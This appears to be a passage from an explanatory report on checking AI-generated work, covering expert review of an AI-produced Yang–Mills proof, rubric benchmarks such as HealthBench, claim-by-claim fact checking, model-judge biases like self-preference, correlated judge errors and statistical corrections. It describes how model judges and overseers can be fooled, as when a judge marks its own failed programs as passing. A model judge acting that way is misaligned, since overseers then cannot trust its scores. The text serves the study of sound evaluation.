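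Submitting AI-written papers to an ordinary conference would solve the problem of blinding, but a developer could submit many papers and report only the acceptances. In the NeurIPS experiment, one committee accepted about 15% of the papers that the other rejected. If ten poor papers each had a 15% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in about 80% of the time.

### The committee on quantum Yang–Mills theory

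In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. There was a Lean version and an ordinary-language version, which ran to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five specialists, chaired by the physicist David Gross.

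Lean's kernel could check the proof's steps, so the committee concentrated on what those steps proved. In a 3 November statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking that the definitions and problem statements were standard in physics and mathematics, and that the Lean version matched the written one.

In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. A kernel could not have detected either problem, because doing so required knowledge of what physicists expect of the theory and of the earlier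 research.

The committee's decision to keep the proof confidential during the review drew protests. *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* (Lausson, 2026) describes a demand by nine mathematicians for immediate publication. The committee replied that the problems it had found showed the value of a short check before release. Those problems show that specialists needed to read the theorem, but they don't show that everyone else had to wait, since outside readers might have found the same gap. The committee accepted that a group should not set the policy it applies. It released the remaining material on 25 November, marked as unassessed, and said it would not delay any further releases before physicists had discussed the matter openly.

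### More work than experts can read

Expert review is slow and expensive. A GDPval comparison took over an hour on average. With nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, grading one model takes about 2,000 hours if graders compare one pair at a time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took specialists days. NeurIPS relied on more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers in 2021, and many fields have far fewer potential reviewers. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, only about 45% came with any Lean code, according to Xena, so readers of the other roughly 400 had no formal proof to start from.

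Evaluators can use automated checks to save experts' time for questions that only experts can answer. For example, physicians can write a rubric once, and a model can then apply it to thousands of answers. Evaluators can also run tests first and send experts only the outputs that pass, plus a random sample of the failures to look for outputs the tests wrongly rejected.

Some results are hard to follow even for the best-placed reader. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a limit on the chance that players who share quantum entanglement can win many copies of a game at once, and he left a stronger version open. OpenAI has since produced a proof of the stronger version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct because there is reportedly a Lean version, but says he will need time to digest it. He calls OpenAI's account of the model's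 reasoning interesting but opaque.

Yuen could judge the result important before he had studied the proof, since the question had long been one of his favourites. But his view of the proof's correctness rests on the reported Lean version, so treating his opinion and the Lean check as separate evidence would count the same check twice. Evaluators should therefore ask reviewers what they checked themselves and what they took on trust.

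Without a formal proof, reviewers can examine a sample of the steps closely. This works well if errors are common, but one wrong step can invalidate a proof, and checking 20 random steps out of 200 would find a single wrong one only 10% of the time. Alternatively, a model can search for errors and the experts can rule on each one it reports, much as the physicists did with Astra's objections.

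## Rubrics, claim-by-claim checking and model judges

A rubric is a written list of the smaller questions behind an overall judgment. A law partner deciding whether a memo is good, for example, answers many such questions, including whether it cites the right rulings and tells the client what to do. With a rubric, a language model can grade memos in the partner's place, and a reader can see where each memo lost marks.

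### Writing and scoring a rubric

Suppose the law firm wants to grade AI-written memos on the non-compete clause. The partner first writes the criteria as yes-or-no questions. "Does the memo address the client's move abroad?" is easier to answer consistently than "Is the analysis sound?", which leaves the judge to decide what "sound" means. She then gives each criterion a weight, using negative weights for criteria that describe faults.

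| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States whether the clause is enforceable | 7 |
| Addresses the client's plan to move abroad | 8 |
| Recommends a next step | 5 |
| Cites a ruling that does not exist | −10 |

The judge receives the request, the memo and the criteria, either one at a time or as a full list, and answers yes or no to each criterion. A program adds the points for every yes and divides by 20, the most a memo can earn. A memo that takes a position on enforceability, recommends a next step and invents a ruling scores (7 + 5 − 10)/20, or 10%.

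A memo that does everything right except for one invented ruling scores 50%, while one with no invented rulings that covers only enforceability scores 35%. The first memo ranks higher, although the firm could never send it to a client. FrontierCode's blocker criteria avoid this problem.

A memo that gets the law wrong still meets the first criterion, "states whether the clause is enforceable", and earns seven points. To prevent this, the partner has to write the right answer into the criterion, which makes it a small reference answer. The last criterion also needs outside information, because a judge without a database of rulings can only guess from memory whether a case exists.

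### HealthBench

The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations, some written by models and some by people trying to find weaknesses in models. The physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 grades answers against them.

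To test whether GPT-4.1 grades as physicians do, OpenAI had physicians judge some of the same answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, which is the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. Macro F1 is a better measure than raw agreement here because the physicians said "met" 77% of the time. A grader that always said "met" would agree with 77% of their verdicts but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

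GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, but both rates ranged from only 55% to 75%. Physicians gave conflicting verdicts on 22.5% of the cases, mostly when an answer was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The odds of a conflict were 2.55 times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked needed context, but real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Better-written conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, though missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

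The comparison also covers just 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. It does not measure how accurately GPT-4.1 applies the other 48,500 or so, many of which concern the details of a single case.

In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests clinicians' own tasks, such as documentation and research. GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored higher on it than physicians did. But scores on such benchmarks depend on the grader, so scores from different graders are hard to compare even if the rubric is the same. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared GPT-5.1 as a grader with a judge that the benchmark's developers had aligned with physicians. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models tested.

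### Checking a research report claim by claim

A rubric works when somebody knows beforehand what a good answer should contain. For a long AI-written survey of scientific literature, checking each statement may be easier than writing a rubric.

Checking each statement in a report against the source it cites misses statements without a citation, and a cited paper may be outdated or chosen to suit the argument. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University therefore compare each sentence with the wider literature and label it supported, inconclusive or contradictory. If any part of a sentence is inconclusive or contradictory, the whole sentence gets that label.

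The team first tried to get reliable labels from specialists with PhD-level training, who checked reports on questions they had posed in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. The team had planted errors in 120 of the 143 hidden claims, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists made 56 mistakes on the hidden claims. Even if they wrongly rejected all 23 sound ones, they must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors.

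Huang and colleagues then let AI checkers challenge the labels, in a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. A checker gives its own verdict on each claim.
2. If the verdict differs from the current label, the checker submits its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor compares this case with the recorded reasons for the current label, and replaces the label if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. The team scores the checker against the revised labels.

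Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3% and finally 90.9%, when the same specialists acted as auditors with a stronger checker in each round. In the first audit, the specialists corrected 32 mistakes by following the checker when it was right and were misled four times when it was wrong. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the improvement to the change of task, because an auditor compares two concrete cases, whereas a specialist working from scratch also has to find the evidence.

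As disagreements became rarer, the number of claims specialists had to look at fell from 621 in the first round to 182 in the last. The whole benchmark still took more than 400 hours of expert time.

The team's checker, DeepFact-Eval, searches for relevant papers and checks the details of a claim against each one. It gave the right verdict on 83.4% of claims with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The best of the older fact-checking programs, which rely on short extracts from search results, reached 58.5%, no better than the score of about 59% from calling every claim supported. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Checking ten related claims together cuts this to $0.21 but lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

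The benchmark probably favours DeepFact-Eval, because versions of it helped shape the labels as challengers in two of the three audits. Huang and colleagues recognise that labels can drift towards the challengers' way of reasoning, and they plan to have experts recheck the benchmark whenever revisions exceed 5% of its verdicts. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, an older dataset that it did not help label.

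After checking each claim, an evaluator still has to decide how to judge the whole report. Suppose a report passes only if no claim is flagged, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of one another. A report with 100 claims, all true, then has a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance of passing, or about 0.6%. If the evaluator instead scores the report by its share of supported claims, a report with 99 supported claims and one dangerously wrong drug dose scores 99%. Giving the flagged claims to an expert, who can decide which ones matter, may be more useful.

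### What the judge has to check against

A user asks an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieves three passages and replies that they do not give enough information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave a model judge this reply three times without the passages, and it found no errors each time. When they added the passages, the judge detected a price of $100–$300 per square foot in one of them.

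A judge can check an output only against what it learned in training unless it is also given a source, a reference answer or the result of running something. In Kumar and colleagues' main comparison, three judges decided whether claims agreed with a document. Their balanced accuracy was 56.5–58.7% without the document and 77.5–79.5% with it, where guessing gives 50%. Providing the document made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

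Reference answers have a similar effect on questions with one right answer. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, had models grade 2,000 answers to reasoning problems, half of them correct. The open model Qwen3-32B graded 95.8% of the answers correctly with a reference answer and 78.9% without one. For most of the other models, accuracy fell by 5 to 18 percentage points without the reference. Some errors remained even with the reference, for example when a judge rejected the right set of numbers because they were in a different order.

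A small model can judge answers well when it has a reference answer to compare them with. In Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava's *SLMJury* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 judged 89.55% of answers correctly when it had the reference, the best result of 16 small judges. When the judges scored open-ended conversations from 1 to 5, Phi-4 came ninth, and its scores correlated at only 0.21 with those of much larger models. A model's accuracy with a reference is therefore poor evidence that it can judge without one.

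Evidence is mixed on whether a reference text helps a model judge when many different outputs are acceptable. *RAVEL* (2026) tested how often a model judge preferred the same piece of writing as people did. For writing complete texts, agreement was 92% with a rubric and a good reference text, 72% without the rubric and 56% without the reference. But Kumar and colleagues found that a reference can reduce a judge's precision, the share of its complaints that are justified. When they gave the judge a correct reference summary along with a news article, it lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article.

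The conflict may arise because the two tasks differ. A well-written reference shows a judge the quality people want, so it can help in choosing between two texts. It is a poor guide to factual errors, because a good summary may include facts that the reference leaves out. The judge may treat these as mistakes, although only the article can show whether they are true.

Judges do not always follow the reference they receive. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and instructed judges to grade by those. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% after the swap, mainly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference but contradicted its own knowledge. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Following the reference matters when an answer has changed since the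 judge's training, but it is a drawback when the reference is wrong, as some of the physicists' solutions were in TheoPhysEval. An evaluator could therefore ask the judge to follow the reference but report any conflict with its own knowledge.

A judge with no reference answer can first solve the problem itself and use its own solution as the reference, though this gives it no new information. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helps judges spot wrong answers when their own answer is right. But when a judge is confident in a wrong answer, it penalises correct ones.

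When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the most relevant 11% of a source, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how a judge's advice affects a model's revisions. The models had to follow instructions that a program could check, such as a word limit, and their first drafts satisfied 84% of them. That figure fell to 70% after the models acted on comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and rose to 87% when they were asked to revise without any comments. Few real systems hide the whole task from the judge, but the score fell nearly as far when the judge saw the user's request without the detailed constraints. The researchers, who work at a start-up called Hosho, wrote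 down their predictions before running the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met their numerical targets.

### Order, length and self-preference

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Researchers measure this by showing each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A judge without this bias should choose the first position half the time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on a set of chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 percentage points away from half, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 and the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19.2.

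Reversing the order of the two answers reveals a judge's order bias, and an evaluator can then count the pair as a tie if the judge's choice changes. Repeating the question in the same order can miss the bias. When Norman and colleagues repeated a test, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical verdicts even though both had a strong order bias.

The bias appears in other languages too. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) covers English, Urdu, Norwegian, Hindi and Yoruba, and on average its judges favoured the first answer in all five. When they compared the overall quality of each pair in both orders, they chose whichever answer came first both times for 16.4% of pairs, and whichever came second both times for 5.4%. Scoring one output at a time against a rubric avoids this problem.

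Findings on length bias are less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011 in every case) between a judge's choice and the difference in length. *PRIMEAPE* compared the judges' preference for longer answers with that of human raters. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. The two studies used different answers, and a correlation with length does not show whether people would have made the same choices. Evaluators should probably measure length bias against human ratings of the outputs they are evaluating.

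A rubric can reward length even when the judge has no preference for long answers, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Apertus-70B on medical questions and raised its HealthBench score from 39.4% to 49.3%, but its answers also became longer. They then applied a correction that deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points to shorter answers. With this correction, the model scored 35.7% before training and 40.3% after, so about half the gain disappeared.

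Judges also tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers, including their own, to medical questions. GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers 2.94 ranks higher than the other judges did, and Claude Opus 5 placed its own 0.97 ranks higher. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also ranked Opus first, so a high win rate for a judge's own answers is weak evidence of bias without an outside opinion of their quality.

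Model judges can favour their own outputs even when grading against yes-or-no criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with programming problems, where running the code shows which criteria it meets. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall. But when a program failed a criterion, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark the criterion as met if it had written the program itself as it was if an unrelated model had.

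This may have little to do with a judge preferring its own work. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program may well misread it the same way when grading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, which checks whether a judge favours its own wrong answers more than equally bad answers from a model of similar ability. If it does not, the cause is probably the difficulty of the question. Either cause is equally harmful to someone who only needs an accurate score.

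Pombal and colleagues had no correct verdicts on HealthBench to compare the judges' verdicts with, so they used the majority vote of five judges. Measured against that vote, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. The bias was worse for criteria that describe faults, and it was worse for subjects such as communication than for accuracy. In a separate test on simple instructions, scoring with a rubric produced much less self-preference than choosing between two outputs.

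The preference may extend to related models. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B on answers written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then had three judges compare it with the original. The trained version won 34.2% of comparisons judged by Qwen3.8-27B and 70.7% of those judged by Muse-Glimmer-30B, which uses the same chat format as gpt-oss. A shared format only hints at a common origin, but the choice of judge clearly determined whether training appeared to help.

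### One paper, five claims

Suppose a model writes a paper about a new method for sorting lists that are nearly in order, such as server logs in which some entries arrive late. The paper makes five claims, and each needs a different kind of check.

| Claim | How to check it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| If no item is more than k places out of position, the method sorts n items with a number of comparisons that grows no faster than n log k | A Lean proof, and a person who reads the formal statement | Whether the program uses this method |
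| The program sorts correctly | Tests that compare its output with a standard sorting program's | Lists unlike the ones tested |
| It is twice as fast as the standard program on server logs | Repeated timings on new logs, by someone else | Other data and other machines |
| The method is new | A search of the literature | Work that the search missed |
| The result is important | The opinion of engineers who sort such logs, and later whether they adopt it | Whether engineers elsewhere would agree |

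The fourth claim is false. A well-known textbook method keeps the next k + 1 items in a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to its smallest item, and needs no more comparisons than the "new" method. Lean would still accept the proof because it doesn't check whether a theorem is new.

An evaluator who used only Lean would learn nothing about the program, which might crash on an empty list. One who used only tests would pass a program that called the standard sorting routine and contained no new method. One who used only timings would favour a program that threw away late entries, because it would have less to sort.

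A literature checker might find the textbook method, but it could not confirm the speed-up, because nobody has published a measurement of this program. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFact-Eval has the same limit, since it reviews existing research and cannot run new experiments. An engineer could say whether faster log sorting would be useful, but would probably accept the proof and the timings without checking them.

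A model judge that reads the paper with a general research rubric would be the least reliable single method. The criteria might be whether the paper states its assumptions, includes a speed comparison with a standard program and discusses earlier work. A paper with invented timings could satisfy all of them. The judge needs the Lean result, the test log, the new timings and the search results as well as the text.

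### Faults that no criterion covers

The paper can pass all five checks and still be wrong. Suppose the program uses the new method only when k is below 1,000 and otherwise runs the standard routine on eight processor cores at once. Some entries in the server logs are 50,000 places out of position, so the program sorts the logs with the standard routine. The theorem is true, the program sorts correctly and anyone can reproduce the speed-up, but the paper's explanation of its main result is wrong because the speed-up comes from the extra cores.

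Someone who has thought of this problem can easily add a criterion that the timed program must use the theorem's method on lists that meet the theorem's condition. It is harder to anticipate the problem before seeing the paper. Similarly, the literature may support every sentence in a research report while the conclusion doesn't follow from them, and a checker that labels one sentence at a time could easily miss that.

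Faults outside the rubric don't affect the score. Under the law firm's rubric, a memo that covered enforceability, the move abroad and the next step would get full marks even if it also advised the client to copy the employer's customer list before leaving. Training can make such gaps more serious, because it doesn't reward a model for avoiding faults the rubric omits. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained six models, the largest gains on HealthBench were in completeness, while communication quality fell in four. They could see that decline only because HealthBench has criteria for communication.

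The partner could add a final criterion, "contains any other serious error". The judge would then have to answer the broad question that the rubric was meant to replace, which models may not do well. When a clinician reviewed 60 items from an early version of Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' training data, model judges found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four invented statements. Those numbers are small, and stronger judges may do better.

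Experts can find the gaps more dependably by reading a sample of outputs without the rubric and writing down every serious fault. If they find 40 faults and ten match no criterion, the rubric misses about a quarter of the faults that experts notice. The partner can then add criteria for those ten, but she needs to repeat the review on new memos, since a model trained on the longer list may make different mistakes.

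## How to assess a judge's independence and grounding

Most readers see an evaluation only after it is finished, often as a single percentage in an announcement. Suppose a vendor offers the law firm a memo-writing tool and announces that, according to a panel of five language models, 66% of the 10,000 memos it wrote were sound. The partner can't reread 10,000 memos, but she can ask what the panel's verdicts are based on (their grounding) and how separate the panel's errors and interests are from the vendor's (its independence).

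An evaluation can be grounded without being independent, and vice versa. An engineer who tests her own company's program has an interest in the result, but anyone can rerun her tests. Someone with no stake in the program may give an honest opinion that nobody can check.

### Tracing one verdict

A single verdict is easier to trace than an average, so the partner asks for one memo that passed and works backwards.

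1. She writes down what the verdict claims. "Sound" turns out to mean that the memo covered at least eight of ten key points.
2. She finds out what the judges compared the memo with. They had the list of key points but no database of rulings.
3. She asks where the list came from. A lawyer employed by the vendor took it from a 2019 handbook, which summarises court rulings.
4. She goes on until she reaches something other than a judgement, or until nobody can tell her what comes next.
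5. Beside each link she notes who checked it, and on how many items. Nobody at the vendor had compared the handbook with rulings made since 2019.

The chain can end in five kinds of place, and each calls for different evidence.

| Where the chain ends | What to ask for | Who should have checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The tests, their output and the environment | Someone who reran them and knows where the expected results came from |
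| Proof | The formal statement and the axioms | A kernel, and a person who read the statement |
| Measurement | The plan, the raw readings and the control | Someone who repeated the measurement |
| Source | The passage itself and its date | Someone who read the passage and not just a summary of it |
| Bare opinion | The reviewer's reasons and field | A second reviewer who had not seen the first verdict |

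Parts of one verdict can rest on different grounds. Whether the memo states the right rule on non-compete clauses can be checked against a court ruling, but its clarity is a matter of opinion. If the vendor combines the two into one score, the partner should ask how many points come from each.

Long chains are fragile even when every link looks good. If each of five links holds for 95% of items, and the failures are unrelated, the chain holds for only about 77%. A link described only as "reviewed by experts", with no number of experts or items, is best treated as unchecked.

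Some verdicts seem to rest on a measurement but actually rest on opinion. Such a verdict can still be true, but believing it requires other evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and cited an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". The sample was also small, and METR's earlier research had shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. METR called the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests of the model pointed the same way and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

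### Who stands behind the judge

Independence has several parts, and a good answer on one does not make up for a bad answer on another.

The partner first asks who wrote the tasks and the answer key. A vendor that writes its own tasks may choose the sort of memo its tool handles well, even unintentionally, for instance by dropping tasks as "ambiguous" after seeing the tool fail them. A task list dated before the first run would rule this out.

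Next she asks whether the judges and the tool come from the same model family or were trained on the same data. Models tend to favour their own answers, but a shared origin matters even without that bias. If the tool and all five judges learned employment law from the same outdated handbook, the tool will repeat the handbook's mistakes and the judges will approve them.

The judges' instructions can also bias their verdicts. A reviewer who knows that a memo has already passed another check, or which company wrote it, may read it less critically. The vendor can publish the full prompt so that the partner can check it for hints of the expected verdict.

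Independence also depends on who chose the judges and who paid them. If a company hires four reviewers and publishes only the most favorable review, the published result is biased even if all four were honest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets minimum standards for outside evaluators, including that they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. An evaluator may also depend on the company for permission to examine its systems again.

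Finally, the partner asks what the judges were not allowed to see, since that affects whether their verdict is right. The vendor's panel had no rulings to consult. She also asks what she is not allowed to see, since that affects whether she can tell if the verdict is right. If the vendor keeps the 10,000 memos private, nobody outside the company can find out how much the lack of rulings affected the verdict.

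### When judges make the same mistakes

The vendor used five judges because one might be wrong, but the extra judges help less if they tend to be wrong about the same memos.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but large and accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

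In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, so a judge can favour a model it has no formal connection with. The overlap was greater among more capable models, so replacing a panel of weak judges with strong ones may reduce errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

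More recent results from Laddha and colleagues are consistent with this. They took their five best small judges, from only two model families, and formed every possible jury of three. Majority voting added only 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy of about 89%. If each judge had erred independently on 11% of the answers, a jury of three would have reached about 97%. Some of the shared errors may come from questions that are hard for every judge, or from mistakes in the answer key that make correct verdicts look wrong. Letting three judges criticise one another's verdicts for up to five rounds lowered accuracy in every version the team tried.

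Zhang and colleagues accepted a Lean translation only if two model judges approved it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 17 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Most of the shared approvals were probably right, but a human audit found a few unfaithful translations among them, and treating the judges' agreement as double confirmation would have been misleading in those cases.

A simple formula shows what correlation costs. Suppose k judges score the same memo, their errors are equally large, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The average of their scores is then as precise as the average of this many unrelated judges:

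effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Five judges count as five independent judges when r = 0 and as only one when r = 1. When r = 0.6, they count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, and adding more judges of the same kind can never raise the number above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

The formula describes averages, but correlated errors also make majority votes less accurate. Suppose three judges each err on 10% of memos. If their errors are independent, the majority errs on 2.8%. If all three behave as one judge on 60% of the memos and independently on the rest, r is 0.6 and the majority errs on 7.1%.

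The r in the formula is the correlation between the judges' errors, not between their verdicts. Two excellent judges nearly always agree because both are right, which is no cause for concern. To calculate r, an evaluator needs items whose correct verdicts are known. For example, Zhang and colleagues compared their two-model rule with an older method, LeanScorer, on 59 translations that people had labelled. The rule was wrong on five, LeanScorer was wrong on 14, and both were wrong on three. If their errors were unrelated, both would have been wrong on about one. These counts give a correlation of 0.26, so the two methods together count as about 1.6 independent judges, though with so few errors the true figure could be very different.

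The formula also doesn't cover a bias that every judge has on every item. If all five judges reward long memos, their average will too, as would the average of 500 such judges. The vendor would gain more from a different kind of check, such as looking up each cited ruling in a database, because the lookup is unlikely to fail on the same memos that fool a language model. Even separately built checks need testing, because they can fail together, as the two Lean kernels did when they accepted the same false disproof.

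### Measuring a judge

The most direct test of the panel is to compare its verdicts with those reached by a better-grounded method. The partner draws 200 of the 10,000 memos at random and has lawyers look up the law for each, without telling them what the panel decided. Comparing the panel with another model that has the same list of key points would show only how often the models agree.

Suppose the lawyers find 140 of the memos sound and 60 unsound. The panel had accepted 126 of the sound memos, so its chance of accepting a correct output, s, is 0.9. It had also accepted six of the unsound ones, so its false-accept rate, f, is 0.1.

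Published evaluations often report the share of accepted outputs that are correct, rather than f. In this example, that share is 126 of 132, or 95%, although the panel accepts one bad memo in ten. The gap was larger in one of Zhang and colleagues' audits. People confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that the two-model rule had accepted, or 96%, but the rule had accepted two of the 12 unfaithful ones, or 17%. With a sample of 12, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 45%. To estimate f, an evaluator has to find enough bad outputs to test the judge on.

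Planting errors is an easy way to get flawed memos. The partner takes memos that the lawyers found sound and changes one thing in each, such as reversing the outcome of a ruling or removing the paragraph about the client's move abroad. She mixes these with untouched memos, so that a judge can't do well by rejecting everything, and counts how many planted errors of each kind the panel catches. If it catches all 30 of one kind, its miss rate for that kind could still be as high as 10%. Planted errors, like mutants of a program, also tend to be simpler than real ones, so this method is better for exposing a weak panel than for estimating f.

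Another check is to replace the judge with one from a different family and keep everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 grade their own agent's translations with the same rubric. It agreed with the original verdict on 89.2% of them, confirming 92% of the acceptances and 84% of the rejections. They also varied the passing grade from 7 to 10. The ranking of the agent's tools by how much they helped stayed the same, but the gap between the share of translations that compiled and the share that passed ranged from 24.7 to 37.9 percentage points. Their evidence about which tool helps most is therefore stronger than their evidence about how many translations are faithful. Replacing the judge can show whether a result depends on the choice of judge, but not which judge is right.

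De Wynter proposed a challenge procedure for assessing evaluators when no trusted labels exist. In small tests on artificial data, an evaluator that knew the labelling rule passed the challenges 100% of the time, while one facing data that followed a different rule passed 5% of the time. However, the data were strings of ones and zeros with exact criteria, and there are no such exact criteria for a legal memo.

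### Correcting the pass rate

Once s and f are known, an evaluator can undo their average effect. If p is the true share of sound memos, the panel accepts ps sound ones and (1 − p)f unsound ones. Solving for p gives:

corrected pass rate = (observed − f) / (s − f)

For the vendor's tool, this is (0.66 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 70%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

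The lawyers had already judged 70% of the sampled memos sound, so the formula adds little for this tool. It is more useful for a rival tool whose memos the same panel graded but no lawyer has read. If the panel passed 58% of the rival's memos, the corrected rate is 60%. The difference between the tools grows from 8 points to 10, because an error-prone judge makes good and bad tools look more alike.

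The correction also enlarges chance errors, since it divides them by s − f. With s = 0.6 and f = 0.5, they would grow tenfold. If the panel passed 95% of some tool's memos, the formula would give an impossible 106%, so s or f must be wrong for that tool. The correction applies only to the total, so the partner can't use it to identify which memos the panel misjudged.

Above all, the formula fails when s and f change, which can happen when the models being judged become better than the judge. Suppose the vendor's next tool makes mistakes so subtle that the panel misses half of them. If 70% of its memos are sound, the panel passes 78%, and correcting with the old f gives an estimate of 85%. The estimate can also be too low, if a better tool uses sound arguments that the panel doesn't recognise. If 90% of its memos are sound but s has fallen to 0.75, the panel passes 68.5%, and correcting with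 the old s gives 73%. Zhang and colleagues saw something like this second case, in which most of an older judge's rejections of two newer models' outputs were mistakes by the judge.

Neither corrected figure looks odd, so the vendor couldn't tell from the data that anything was wrong. Someone has to label a fresh sample from each new model. If the lawyers can no longer judge the new memos either, the vendor has no reliable labels for correcting the figures.

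### Prediction-powered inference

Fresh labels are expensive, and 200 of them leave a good deal of uncertainty. On their own, they put the tool's true rate at 70% give or take 6.4 percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level. The panel's 10,000 verdicts have almost no sampling error, but they are biased. In 2023 the statisticians Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which combines a few trusted labels with many cheap ones:

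estimate = judge's pass rate on all outputs + average of (trusted label − judge's verdict) on the labelled outputs

Each label or verdict counts as 1 for sound and 0 for unsound. In the lawyers' sample of 200 memos, the panel had wrongly rejected 14 and wrongly accepted 6, so the lawyers' labels exceed the panel's verdicts by an average of (14 − 6)/200, or 4 points. Adding this to the panel's 66% gives 70%, now with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Without the panel, the lawyers would have needed to label about 400 memos to get that margin.

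The gain comes from correcting for luck in the sample. Suppose the 200 memos happened to be easier than average, so that the lawyers passed 74% of them and the panel passed 70%. The panel's lower rate of 66% on the full set would show that the sample was easy. Adding the 4-point gap between the lawyers and the panel to that 66% would again give an estimate of 70%.

A bad judge helps little and can make the estimate less precise. If the panel had passed half the memos at random, the margin would have widened to about 9 points, wider than it would be without the panel. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the labels poorly.

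This method measures the panel's bias on the outputs in question, so unlike the correction formula, it doesn't assume that s and f carry over from an earlier model. It needs the labelled memos to be a random sample of those outputs. If the vendor picks which 200 the lawyers read, the margin of error is invalid. The method also treats the trusted labels as true, so any mistake the lawyers regularly make will bias the estimate.

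### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

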